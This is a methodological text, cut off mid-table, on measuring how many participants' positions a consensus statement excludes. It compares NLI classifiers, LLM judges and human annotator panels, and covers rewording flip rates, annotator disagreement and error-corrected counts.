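Doubts about using general NLI classifiers on legal texts go back several years. Brackin reports that such models exceed 90% accuracy on general benchmarks, but that a DeBERTa-large model trained on two of the main general datasets reached 66.34% on the statute-law task at COLIEE 2023, a competition in legal text processing. He attributes the COLIEE figure to two 2024 publications, one by Kim and colleagues and one by Goebel and colleagues. That figure is for an older classifier on an entailment task, so it does not show how well current language models detect contradictions.

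One reason for the drop may be that classifiers learn shortcuts. Brackin cites Gururangan and colleagues (2018) and McCoy and colleagues (2019), who found that NLI models rely on accidental patterns in their training data. For instance, if people who write contradictory examples often insert "not", a model can score well by associating "not" with contradiction. The table gives an invented policy pair on which each of three shortcuts would fail.

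| Shortcut | Statement | Position | Correct label | Likely wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many shared words suggest entailment | The council should fund the library instead of the swimming pool. | The council should fund the swimming pool instead of the library. | Contradiction | Entailment |
| Negation words suggest contradiction | Parliament should lower the voting age to 16 for every election. | Sixteen-year-olds should not have to wait until they are 18 to vote. | Entailment | Contradiction |
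| The hypothesis alone suggests the label | Polling stations should open at 6 a.m. | Nobody under 18 should ever vote. | Neutral | Contradiction |

The first shortcut can make a model miss real exclusions. Consensus statements are especially prone to this because the model that drafts them works from participants' own texts and tends to reuse their words. Real regulations can cause the same problem. Wu and colleagues' word-matching program misjudged a pair in which the US regulator specifies a "modified Mayo score" of 5 to 9 for ulcerative colitis and the EU regulator specifies a "full Mayo score" of 9 to 12. The wording is almost the same, but the scales and thresholds differ.

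The second shortcut can bias the count towards one side of a debate. Opponents of a proposal often write that Parliament "should not" do something, while supporters write that it "should". A classifier that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction would report more exclusions among the opponents, even for a statement that takes no side.

In the third pair, the classifier gives the same label whatever the statement is, possibly because words such as "nobody" and "ever" appeared in many contradictory training examples. The analyst can check for this by running all the positions against an unrelated text, such as a recipe. Any contradiction the classifier reports must then be a false alarm. Rewording positions without changing their meaning can expose the other two shortcuts.

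An LLM judge may share some of these habits, and the WhatsApp example shows that it can also react to superficial differences. The recipe check takes very little effort, so it is worth running on any judge.

### Choosing a judge

For a small pool, an LLM judge is the better choice. Five drafts and 200 positions make 1,000 pairs, which would cost between three cents and about seven dollars to judge at the prices paid by Baker and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. The judge should see one pair at a time, with a definition of exclusion in the prompt. Using models from two companies helps, since each is likely to miss some exclusions. A person should then read a random sample of the pairs that neither model flags and every pair that either model flags, because many of the flags will be wrong.

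A large consultation might produce 50,000 positions and 20 drafts, which makes a million pairs. Labelling them all would cost about $30 with the simple Llama prompt and about $6,500 with Screen-Confirm. A sensible compromise is to run an inexpensive language model on every pair and a stronger one on the pairs it flags. The stronger model should also judge a random sample of the rest, to estimate how many exclusions the first model misses. Merging duplicate positions beforehand reduces the cost without losing any conflicts.

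A 12% false-alarm rate on 50,000 positions would produce 6,000 false exclusions for each draft. People can't read every flagged pair at this scale, so the analyst needs a hand-labelled sample to estimate the judge's error rates.

An NLI classifier is still useful if participants' texts must stay on the organisers' own computers, or if others must be able to reproduce the exact labels years later. Brackin's pilot suggests setting a low threshold and checking a sample of the pairs below it. Training the classifier on some of the hand-labelled pairs may also help. Burnham and colleagues tested whether classifiers could detect tweets that played down the threat of COVID-19, and their larger classifier needed only ten labelled tweets to match an earlier model trained on about 2,000. That task is closer to stance detection than to judging what a policy statement rules out, which may take more examples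 to learn.

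## Checking whether rewording changes the result

A system such as the Habermas Machine drafts many candidate statements, and some may differ only in phrasing. A model or an analyst also chose the wording of the positions in the pool when splitting up participants' texts. Two statements with the same meaning exclude the same positions, so any difference in the number counted as excluded comes from the judge. A judge whose answers change with the wording will rank one statement above the other even though both commit the group to the same thing.

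The flip rate measures how serious this problem is. It is the share of labels that change when somebody rewords a text without changing its meaning. Researchers have measured similar quantities for NLI classifiers and LLM judges, but the studies below used general inference datasets, quiz questions, essays and records of model reasoning, not consensus statements.

### Five rewordings of one hypothesis

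*Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein, 2024) describes a four-step test of six NLI classifiers, all built on models from 2019 and 2020.

1. The team kept only the pairs that the classifier labelled correctly in their original wording.
2. A language model, Flan-T5-XL, rephrased each hypothesis. The premise stayed the same.
3. The classifier compared each paraphrase with the original hypothesis. The team kept a paraphrase only if the classifier found that each text entailed the other, and continued until every hypothesis had five.
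4. The classifier labelled the premise with each of the five paraphrases. A pair counted as changed if at least one of the five labels differed from the original one.

For example, "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" entails "Sweat built up upon his face", and it should also entail "The sweat had built up on his face."

On MultiNLI, the dataset the classifiers were trained on, 12.92% of the pairs changed label on at least one of their five paraphrases. On two other datasets, the average was 23.71%. The paper's abstract calls these figures performance degradations, but they don't measure a fall in accuracy. The flip rate per paraphrase is between 2.6% and 12.9% on MultiNLI, and between 4.7% and 23.7% on the other datasets. The lower bounds assume that every affected pair flipped on only one paraphrase, and the upper bounds assume that it flipped on all five.

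The average for the other datasets also combines very different results. The figure was 16.5% on SNLI, a collection of fairly simple sentences, and between 41% and 49% on the three parts of ANLI, which people wrote to defeat NLI models. The classifiers had labelled only 27% to 53% of the ANLI pairs correctly, so many of those labels may have been correct by chance.

The direction of a label change matters for an exclusion count. On MultiNLI, 11.2% of the contradictions lost that label under at least one paraphrase, which would remove an exclusion in the exclusion test. Of the neutral pairs, 14.3% changed, but the team does not report how many became contradictions, which would add false exclusions, rather than entailments. They report that more than half of all changes were to the opposite label, but that total is misleading because it includes every change from neutral, which has no opposite.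 Among the contradictions, 3.7% became entailments, about a third of those that changed.

### What the classifier's own filter does to the estimate

The filter in the third step can bias the result in either direction. It removes any paraphrase that the classifier fails to recognise as equivalent, and those are probably the ones it is most likely to mislabel. The measured flip rate may therefore understate how often ordinary rewording changes the label. But the classifier may also accept a paraphrase that changes the meaning, and the test would then count a correct new label as a flip.

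Two annotators checked 100 of the paraphrases and judged 99% of them equivalent to the originals. If 1% of all the paraphrases are faulty, about 5% of the pairs would have at least one faulty paraphrase among their five, though not every fault would change the label.

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, call this filter "extremely stringent". They asked crowdworkers to write the paraphrases instead, and one of the three researchers checked every one. This produced 7,782 paraphrased versions of 1,000 reasoning problems. On three of their four datasets, the classifier RoBERTa was more consistent when a model had written the paraphrases than when people had. Tests that use only machine-written paraphrases may therefore make a judge look more consistent than it would be on participants' own words.

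Srikanth and colleagues also worked out how much of a model's inaccuracy depends on phrasing. Their measure, paraphrastic consistency, is the probability that a model is either right on both of two wordings of a problem or wrong on both. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, then

consistency = 1 − 2 × average of θ(1 − θ)

A model with 80% accuracy might answer 80% of the problems correctly in every wording and the rest incorrectly in every wording. Its consistency would be 1, and none of its errors would depend on the wording. Another model with the same accuracy might answer every problem correctly in 80% of its wordings. Its consistency would be 0.68, and a different wording might have avoided any of its errors.

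RoBERTa fell between these extremes, with accuracy of 78% to 88% on the paraphrased problems and consistency of 86% to 92%. Under the team's formulas, wording accounts for about 38% to 45% of the variation in whether its answers were correct. Shortcuts such as associating "not" with contradiction don't fully explain its inconsistency, because it was also inconsistent on problems that probably offered no such shortcut.

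These figures may not carry over to exclusion. They come from two other tasks, deciding whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely and choosing the more plausible of two explanations. The team also allowed paraphrases that are too loose for the exclusion test. "The man got a discount" could become "The man saved 10% with a coupon", because the answer to the problem stayed the same. A similar paraphrase of a policy statement would change "the voting age should come down" to "the voting age should come down to 16", which excludes more positions.

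### Shortened texts

Analysts often shorten positions when they prepare a pool, and a classifier may fail to recognise a very terse text as equivalent to the full one. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (*CAVEWOMAN*, 2026) measured this while studying whether language models cost less to run if they read or write in clipped sentences. They made 70 pairs of full and shortened texts at each of three levels of shortening, deleting words according to their part of speech. The table shows how often a DeBERTa classifier failed to find that the two texts entailed each other.

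| Level | What the shortened text contains | Missed equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraphic | Everything except determiners (such as "the" and "every"), prepositions, conjunctions, particles, "to" and modal verbs | 2.9% |
| Keywords | Nouns, verbs and numbers | 28.6% |
| Noun phrases | Nouns and numbers | 50.0% |

Adeyemi and colleagues treat all the pairs as equivalent by construction, so they count every failure as a classifier error. That assumption would not hold for policy texts. Even the first level deletes "should", "may", "every", "some" and "if". The second also deletes "not", so "Parliament should lower the voting age" and "Parliament should not lower the voting age" both become "Parliament lower voting age". A classifier would be right not to treat the short version as equivalent to either.

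The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of error rates in an exclusion test, but they still give good reason to write positions as full sentences instead of notes.

### Rewording and LLM judges

An LLM judge's label can depend on the wording of the instruction as well as the wording of the two texts. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested the effect of the instruction's wording on 25 judges and 880 items. In one pair of instructions, the first asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and the second asked "Is the following statement accurate?", each followed by a request for yes or no. Every judge received each item four times, twice with each instruction. Because language models' answers vary from run to run, a judge sometimes disagrees with itself on an identical prompt. The team could subtract the rate of this disagreement from the rate of disagreement between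 the two wordings.

Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, but the effect exceeded the preset threshold for practical importance on only two. The largest effect, about three times the next largest, was on rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. It remained the largest when the team reduced the scale to two values, so the effect may be partly due to coherence being a vague concept. An instruction that defines "excludes" precisely may therefore be more stable under rewording than a question about how far two texts conflict.

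*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found low agreement when judges received four rewordings of the same prompt, although human reviewers had checked that the meaning was unchanged. No style of phrasing, such as giving the judge a role, consistently raised agreement across models. This is another reason to use the same prompt for every statement in a comparison.

Rewording the text that the judge assesses seems to do less harm. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) paraphrased model responses and student essays and checked whether four LLM judges still gave the expected score. The judges generally made fewer errors with paraphrases than with the other changes. Extra blank lines, spaces and indentation often caused more errors than paraphrasing did, so an analyst should give all statements the same layout. The lowest result on the paraphrase test was 40%, for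 Gemini 2.5 Pro grading essays on a scale of 1 to 6. Most of the tests had only about ten items, so these results are preliminary.

A larger test found no clear effect of rewording on accuracy. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), the judges had to find the step where a process went wrong, and another model rewrote the reasoning at that step. Over 285 records, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.6% to 58.9%, both well within the margin of error. But accuracy can stay the same while some labels change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

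Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models six sets of multiple-choice questions, with each question in its original wording and five paraphrases. On average, a model's answer changed with the wording for between 15% and 30% of the questions. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every set. This is only mildly reassuring for a comparison of statements, because the researchers averaged over many hundreds of questions, whereas a pool may contain only 40 positions. Most of the models were also small or are now old.

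None of these tests used a current LLM judge to identify contradictions between policy texts, so an analyst has to measure the flip rate on the statements and positions being tested.

### How flips change a count

Random flips might seem likely to cancel out, but usually they don't. In an illustrative example, a statement truly excludes 12 of 40 positions. The judge labels the original wording correctly, and a rewording flips each label with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. On average, 10.8 of the 12 true exclusions survive and 2.8 of the other 28 positions become false exclusions, so the expected count is 13.6. For a pool of N positions, a true count of T and a flip probability of f, the expected count is

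T × (1 − f) + (N − T) × f

The standard deviation is the square root of N × f × (1 − f), or about 1.9 here. The same 10% flip probability affects other counts as follows.

| True count out of 40 | Expected count after rewording |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 12 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 28 |

Flips raise any count below half of the pool because more labels can change to "excludes" than away from it. They also multiply the difference between two statements' counts by 1 − 2f, where f is the fraction of labels that flip. When f is 0.1, for example, the difference between true counts of 12 and 0 shrinks to 9.6.

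The random variation matters as much when two statements have similar counts. If one truly excludes 12 positions and another 9, the expected difference after rewording is only 2.4, and the second will get the higher count about one time in seven. The counts for two rewordings of the same statement will differ by three or more about one time in three. If someone drafts several phrasings and keeps the one with the highest count, it may have scored highest by luck alone, even if nobody tried to raise the score.

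An analyst doesn't know which labels are correct and can only see how often two wordings disagree. This disagreement rate is higher than the flip probability in the example. If each wording independently has a 10% chance of a wrong label, the two disagree when exactly one label is wrong, which happens for 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs.

### When a rewording changes the meaning

A flip rate is meaningful only if the rewordings are equivalent. An earlier version of the JudgeSense benchmark, which Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew after review, included an instruction that reversed the meaning of the answers. Judges that answered both wordings correctly therefore appeared inconsistent.

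A practical way to check whether two wordings are equivalent for the exclusion test is to look for a position that one excludes and the other does not. If there is one, the wordings are not equivalent, and the judge should give different labels. The table applies this check to invented rewordings of "Parliament should lower the voting age to 16 for every election."

| Rewording | Change | Position that gives it away | Label before and after |
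|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament ought to reduce the voting age to 16 in all elections. | None | None | Same |
| Parliament may lower the voting age to 16 for every election. | Weaker modal | The voting age should stay at 18 for all elections. | Excludes, then compatible |
| Parliament must lower the voting age to 16 for every election. | Stronger modal | Parliament may leave the voting age at 18. | Compatible, then excludes |
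| Parliament should lower the voting age to 16 for some elections. | Quantifier | Sixteen-year-olds should vote in local elections only. | Excludes, then compatible |
| Once schools teach politics properly, Parliament should lower the voting age to 16 for every election. | Condition | Schools do not yet teach politics properly, and until they do, the voting age for general elections should stay at 18. | Excludes, then compatible |
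| Parliament should lower the voting age for every election. | Missing number | The voting age should be 17 for all elections. | Excludes, then compatible |

A similarity score would probably miss these changes. A simple program can list the modal verbs, negations, quantifiers, numbers, conditions and exceptions in each version and flag any that appear in only one. It will also flag harmless substitutions such as "all" for "every", so a person should make the final decision.

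The person should also look for missing clauses and reversed roles. Srikanth and colleagues rejected a crowdworker's version of "Mike's parents said they couldn't go, but they did" because it left out that they went. They rejected another because it turned parents who did not show up into parents whom nobody came to see. Dropping an exception from a consensus statement, or swapping who must consult whom, would be the same kind of mistake.

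An NLI model can help with a first pass if it isn't the judge whose flip rate the analyst is measuring. The analyst should not automatically discard the rewordings the model rejects, since that would bring back the bias of Arakelyan and colleagues' filter.

### A procedure for measuring the flip rate

1. **Write the rewordings.** Prepare two rewordings of each statement and two of each position, and have a person check them as above. People should write at least some of them, because models find human paraphrases harder.
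2. **Add controls.** Include a few edits that do change the meaning, such as those in the table, and check that the label changes when it should. Dev and colleagues pair the two kinds of test in this way. Without controls, a judge that answered "silent" to everything would have a perfect flip rate of zero. Among the smaller models that Lunardi and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones were in fact the less accurate.
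3. **Judge every combination in both orders.** Three versions of the statement and three of the position make nine combinations, or 18 judgments with each order. A pool of 40 positions then needs 720 judgments per statement.
4. **Measure the judge's own noise.** Run the original wordings a second time without any change.
5. **Calculate the flip rates.** Count only changes to or from "excludes", because a change from "silent" to "compatible" doesn't affect the count. Report separate rates for rewording the statement, rewording the positions and reversing the order.
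6. **Average the labels.** For each position, divide the number of "excludes" labels by 18. Count the position as excluded if the result is more than half.

If rewording the statement changes 5 of 40 labels (12.5%) and repeating the identical prompt changes 2 (5%), wording accounts for about 7.5 percentage points and the rest is noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that this subtraction is misleading for a very noisy judge, because its agreement is already too low to fall much further. They do not interpret a result if repeating the prompt gives the same label for fewer than 90% of the items.

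The cut-off in the last step matters because averaging alone does not remove the bias. If a statement excludes nothing and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, every position will average about 0.1, and the 40 averages will add up to about 4. Counting only the positions whose average is above one half removes most of this error. With five independent judgments per position, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. A true count of 0 would then become about 0.3 on average, and a true count of 12 would become about 12.1.

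Real judgments on the same pair are not independent, so the improvement will be smaller. A pair that confuses the judge in one wording is more likely to confuse it in another, and averaging can't correct a mistake the judge makes in every wording. The averages still help identify which positions a person should check. A position with 18 "excludes" labels out of 18 needs only an occasional spot check, but someone should read a position with 11 out of 18 before it is counted.

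## Using human judges

Every method so far leaves some pairs for a person to judge, such as those on which a model's labels change with the wording. But people may have a stake in the answer, and careful readers often disagree about what a text rules out. The analyst has to choose the judges and decide what to do when they disagree.

### Who should judge

The author of a position knows best what it means. The teacher who replied "Not yet" could tell the analyst whether the reply was only about general elections. But an author who dislikes the consensus statement may say it contradicts their position, because "this contradicts what I wrote" is a stronger complaint than "I don't like this". An author who wants to endorse the statement may overlook a real conflict. Authors may also compare the statement with opinions they never wrote down instead of with the text.

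Other participants know which options the group discussed and what local terms mean, but they also have a stake in the outcome. Supporters of a draft may deny that it excludes anyone to win more signatures, while opponents may exaggerate the conflicts. Judges may also recognise who wrote a position and react to that person rather than to what it says.

Outsiders who don't know where a draft came from have less reason to favour it. They can still have strong views on the voting age, and they may misread a text that depends on something said in the meeting. Nobody appears to have measured any of these biases in an exclusion test, so this comparison is based only on reasoning.

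Outsiders are probably the best main panel. Authors can help by checking that the rewritten position is what they meant, before they see any draft. A second panel, made up of equal numbers of participants from each side, is useful if the organisers want to know how the group itself reads the statement.

### Disagreement that more labels do not remove

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether collecting more labels would reveal the right answer, as it would if judges disagreed only because some were careless. They took premise-hypothesis pairs from five NLI datasets and asked 50 people per pair to mark on a sliding scale how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise. After they removed unreliable workers and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 labels each.

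For each pair, they set aside ten labels and fitted two models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve, which is what random error around one true answer would produce, and the second could combine several curves. Most pairs had one centre. But for 20% of pairs, the second model had another cluster with more than a fifth of the weight, and the models with extra clusters tended to predict the held-out labels better. In one disputed pair, the label depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

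More context did not reduce disagreement either. In an experiment that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call exploratory, people compared two words, then two sentences that differed only in those words, then a paragraph with a sentence. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring, which could explain some of the increase. The evidence for separate clusters also grew between words and sentences, which tiredness would not easily explain, but it hardly changed between sentences and paragraphs.

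Giving judges the full transcript of a deliberation may therefore be a poor way to get them to agree. They could discuss the pairs instead. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) compares adding context with letting annotators deliberate on tasks such as rating the toxicity of comments. It measures ambiguity and disagreement separately. An analyst could try the same comparison on a small batch of pairs, provided the judges record their own labels before talking.

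ChaosNLI is the largest collection of repeated labels. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) describe it in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. They gathered 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. In one pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the first five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the next 100 chose neutral.

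These rates apply to pairs selected for disagreement. The changed labels make up only about 4% to 5% of the two full development sets. Still, a three-to-two vote is weak evidence of what most readers think. If 60% of all potential judges would choose "excludes", most members of a random panel of five would vote against it 32% of the time.

### Why judges split

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) examines a sample of the MultiNLI pairs and identifies ten causes of disagreement between annotators, in three groups: uncertainty about what the sentences mean, gaps in the instructions, and annotators' habits. The table shows the four most common causes, with invented policy pairs as examples. Each share is the proportion of pairs with that cause alone, out of 389 pairs from a first round for which a cause could be identified.

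| Cause | Share | Statement | Position | Why judges might split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable inference | 29% | Schools should spend more on teaching politics. | Total spending on schools should not rise. | The money would probably be new, but it could come from other subjects. |
| Word meaning | 17% | Polling stations should stay open late. | Polling stations should close at 9 p.m. | Some people think 9 p.m. is late. |
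| Unclear reference | 12% | The minister should resign. | The minister should stay in office. | The texts may refer to different ministers. |
| Small addition | 12% | The council should open more polling stations. | The council should open more polling stations, as residents have asked. | Some people ignore the extra claim about residents. |

The judging instruction given earlier deals with some of these. Under it, judges assume that both texts concern the same place, time and measure, and adding "and the same people" would settle most cases like the third. Judges also can't choose "excludes" if someone could reasonably accept both texts, so they should mark the first pair "compatible" however likely the conflict is. The fourth split is between "affirms" and "compatible", so it doesn't affect the exclusion count.

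Better instructions may therefore produce more agreement than these studies found. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski kept their instructions light because they wanted natural judgments. But no instructions can list every vague word, and judges will still disagree about which readings are reasonable.

Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) make a similar distinction in *From Disagreement to Understanding*. They argue that clearer guidelines can usually fix gaps in the instructions, while ambiguity in the texts reflects real differences in interpretation. For instance, "John likes Mary" seems to contradict "John doesn't know Mary", but not if Mary is a celebrity he admires from a distance. They propose checking each pair for ambiguity, writing out the possible readings, and then labelling each reading. This is a position paper, and they note that no dataset yet marks pairs by type of ambiguity, so for now a person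 has to do the checking. That is feasible for a short consensus statement.

A program can't reliably identify the pairs that need more judges from words such as "not", "every", "most" and "only". *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) tested features of this kind on the 3,113 ChaosNLI pairs and found that they explained only 3% to 5% of the variation in how much annotators disagreed. Given one pair with above-average disagreement and one with below-average disagreement, a classifier using these features would rank the two correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hypotheses with words that reverse or block the usual inferences attracted slightly more disagreement, but errors in the program that tagged them could account for most of the difference. ChaosNLI also leaves out pairs on which the original annotators mostly agreed,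 so the features might explain more in a wider sample. A list of such words is still useful for spotting rewordings that change the meaning.

### What judges' reasons reveal

A label alone doesn't show whether a judge understood the task. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which annotators explained their labels, and sorted the explanations into eight kinds of reasoning. When four annotators all chose the same label, only 76% of the pairs of explanations were of the same kind in one dataset, and 62% in the other. Annotators were more likely to choose the same label when they gave the same kind of reason than to give the same kind of reason when they chose the same label.

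In one item, the premise describes an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Two annotators relied on the premise leaving this open, but one chose neutral and the other chose contradiction because "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." In an exclusion test, choosing contradiction here would be a mistake, since leaving something out doesn't rule it out, and the analyst would find the mistake only by reading the annotator's reason.

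Individual annotators also differed in how often they chose neutral. Of four people who labelled the same items, one chose it nearly 60% of the time and another only 44%. Each person should therefore label all the drafts in a comparison, as with LLM judges.

### Whether a model can replace the panel

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found that one common way of training language models to reason makes them worse at predicting how a panel of human judges would split. The method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. The team compared DeepSeek-R1 models trained this way with conventional models that were built on the same base models and had learned from human preferences between answers.

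The models had to estimate what share of annotators would apply a label, such as hate speech, to a text. In 50 matched comparisons on texts where the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators, the reasoning-trained models came closer to the human split than the conventional models only 18% of the time. Asking the conventional models to think step by step improved their estimates in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself was not the problem. Ni and colleagues suspect that training on questions with one right answer makes a model less able to represent several defensible answers. In 85% of 40 cases they read closely, the reasoning-trained model focused on the guidelines and assumed that everybody would apply them the same way.

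They also compared two ways of getting the estimate: asking the model directly what share of people would choose the label, and sampling ten answers and counting how many chose it. Asking directly was better in 98% of comparisons on the disputed texts, so ten answers from one model are a poor substitute for answers from ten people.

None of those tasks was NLI. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used ChaosNLI and reached a more favourable result. It compared the probabilities that seven reasoning models gave to each label, before and after writing out their reasoning, with the 100 human labels. On the SNLI and MultiNLI pairs, reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the human shares in 12 of 14 cases. On MultiNLI, however, five of the seven models became less likely to pick the human majority label.

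The team then gave each model reasoning written by other models. On MultiNLI, the reasoning text explained over 99% of the variation in how often the top label matched the human majority, but only 9% of the variation in how far the probabilities were from the human shares. The choice of model explained 83% of the variation in that distance. The written reasoning therefore largely determines which label a model ranks first, but how much probability it gives the other labels depends mostly on the model.

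The two findings are compatible because Ni and colleagues compared models with different training, while Chen and colleagues compared the same models before and after reasoning. Neither study shows that one model can replace a human panel. If a single LLM judge answers "excludes", the analyst can't tell whether all ten people would agree or only six, even if the model gives the same answer ten times.

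A model can still help decide where to use human judges. In the ChaosNLI study, models from around 2020 were almost perfect on pairs where people agreed but barely better than guessing where people disagreed. Jiang and de Marneffe trained a classifier with an extra label, "complicated", to find disputed pairs in advance. Its best run caught 64% of them, and 61% of the pairs it flagged were disputed. An analyst could use a current LLM to estimate the share of readers who would choose each label, then send the pairs it predicts are disputed to people. People should also judge a random sample of the pairs it labels clear, since it will miss some disputes.

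### A protocol for the panel

1. Remove the names of participants from the positions, and hide who or what wrote each draft and how the group voted on it. Present the pairs in random order.
2. Recruit at least ten outsiders with a range of views on the topic. Give them the judging instruction, the four labels and any agreed background facts.
3. Start with 10 to 12 practice pairs and explain the correct label after each mistake. Include a position whose author would dislike the statement but could consistently accept it, a position on which the statement is silent, and a pair that looks contradictory until one thinks of another reading.
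4. For each pair, ask for a label and a one-sentence reason, plus the conflicting words if the label is "excludes".
5. Have five judges label each pair independently, and add five more if the first five are not unanimous about exclusion.
6. Mix in clear pairs with known labels, about one in ten, to check that judges are still paying attention.
7. After all the labelling, ask each judge separately how far they approve of each statement.
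8. Publish the number of judges who chose each label for every pair, along with the reasons.

Nie and colleagues used practice pairs and hidden checks in the same way, and blocked anyone who scored below 75% on either. About 40% of applicants failed an entry test of five easy pairs, and the team later blocked 14%. For every test pair, more than 95% of 50 annotators had agreed on the answer. This precaution matters because checking judges against a disputed pair would penalise those who hold a legitimate minority reading.

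*The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) supports the third kind of practice pair. It attributes some disagreement to annotators' difficulty imagining a different scenario, and suggests that practice in finding more readings would help them recognise neutral cases.

The question about approval gives judges a place to express dislike and lets the analyst test for bias. Suppose the judges who dislike a statement mark 30% of the positions as excluded, while those who like it mark 15% of the same positions. The analyst can't tell from these numbers which group is closer to the truth, but can read the reasons judges gave for the pairs where the groups differ. Asking about approval last keeps the question from influencing the labels.

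Five judges are a reasonable start because smaller panels often agree unanimously by chance. If 60% of potential judges would choose "excludes", three judges would all agree 28% of the time, and five would do so 9% of the time. Five drafts and 40 positions make 200 pairs, or 1,000 judgments with five judges each. At a minute per judgment, that is about 17 hours of work, or less than an hour each for 20 people, plus time for the hidden checks and the extra judges for disputed pairs.

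### When judges split six to four

In an invented example, the statement is "Sixteen-year-olds should have a vote on how their council is run." The position is "The voting age for council elections should stay at 18." Ten judges give these answers:

| Judges | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Excludes | People vote on how a council is run by electing councillors. |
| 1 | Excludes | The statement does not mention keeping the age at 18. |
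| 4 | Compatible | The council could hold a separate ballot of young people on its plans. |

The sixth judge has confused silence with contradiction, so the analyst should explain the rule and ask for a new label. If that judge switches to "compatible", the panel is tied. The other nine disagree about what "a vote" means. The five who chose "excludes" may not have thought of a separate ballot, so the analyst can show them that reading and ask whether it is reasonable. If they accept it, the instruction requires them to change their label. If they think it is too strained, they really do disagree with the other four. The analyst should report the first labels and any revised ones.

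Suppose the split is still six to four. Under a majority rule, the pair adds one to the exclusion count. The alternative is a fractional exclusion, which adds the share of judges who chose "excludes", here 0.6. The choice can change which draft excludes more:

| Draft | Judges' labels | Majority count | Fractional count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 chose "excludes" for each of five positions, and none did for the rest | 5 | 3.0 |
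| B | 10 of 10 chose "excludes" for each of four positions, and none did for the rest | 4 | 4.0 |

The majority rule counts a six-to-four vote the same as a unanimous one. Draft A scores higher even though the judges disagree about every one of its exclusions. Ten judges are also too few to establish what most potential judges would choose. When six out of ten choose "excludes", a standard 95% interval for the share of all potential judges who would choose it runs from 31% to 83%.

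Fractions preserve this information, but stray errors add up in them, as they do when an analyst averages a model's labels over several rewordings.

What a fraction means depends on why the judges disagree. Jiang and de Marneffe point out that the same label shares can arise because each annotator is unsure how likely the hypothesis is, or because each is quite sure but they read the text differently. In the council example, the judges read the text differently, so 0.6 estimates the share of readers who think the statement rules the position out, not a degree of exclusion. In the earlier pair about school spending, six judges might choose "excludes" because the extra money would probably be new. A probable conflict is not an exclusion under the truth criterion, so those six labels are mistakes and the fraction should be zero.

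The majority count, with ties counted as not excluded, is the better main result because it is easy to explain and isolated mistakes don't accumulate. The analyst should report the fractional count next to it and list the pairs that three to seven out of ten judges marked "excludes". If the two counts rank the drafts differently, the analyst should report that the order depends on those disputed pairs.

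If the group can still change the text, it can remove the ambiguity. It could write "Sixteen-year-olds should vote in council elections", which clearly excludes the position, or "The council should hold a separate ballot of 16-year-olds on its plans", which clearly does not.

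## Computing the count and its error

The exclusion count is the number of pairs labeled as exclusions. Judges miss some exclusions and wrongly flag other positions as excluded, so this count can be far from the true one. In an invented example with ten participants and a pool of 40 positions, the judge flags 12 positions as excluded by a definite statement and 4 as excluded by a vague one.

### From labels to a rate

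Let x be 1 for each position the judge labels "excludes" and 0 for every other position. The raw count is the sum of these values, and for a pool of N positions,

rate = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

The definite statement has a rate of 12/40, or 30%, and the vague one has a rate of 10%.

To give each participant the same influence, the analyst first works out the share r of each person's own positions that the judge flagged, then averages over the P participants:

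participant-weighted rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_P) / P

If all ten participants wrote four positions each, the participant-weighted rate for the definite statement is also 30%. Suppose instead that one participant wrote 13 positions, including 8 of the 12 flagged ones, and the other nine wrote three each. The rate is then (8/13 + 4/3) / 10, or 19%. The cluster-weighted rate uses the same formula, with clusters of similar positions in place of participants.

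The count of participants with at least one flagged position is very sensitive to false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of non-excluded positions, a participant with four such positions has a 34% chance of at least one false flag.

### How judge error distorts the rate

Suppose the judge has a detection rate d of 0.65 and a false-alarm rate f of 0.10. If the statement truly excludes T of the N positions, the expected number of flags is

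T × d + (N − T) × f

The earlier formula for random flips is the special case where d = 1 − f. The table applies the general version to the pool of 40.

| True exclusions | Correct flags | False flags | Total flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 100% |
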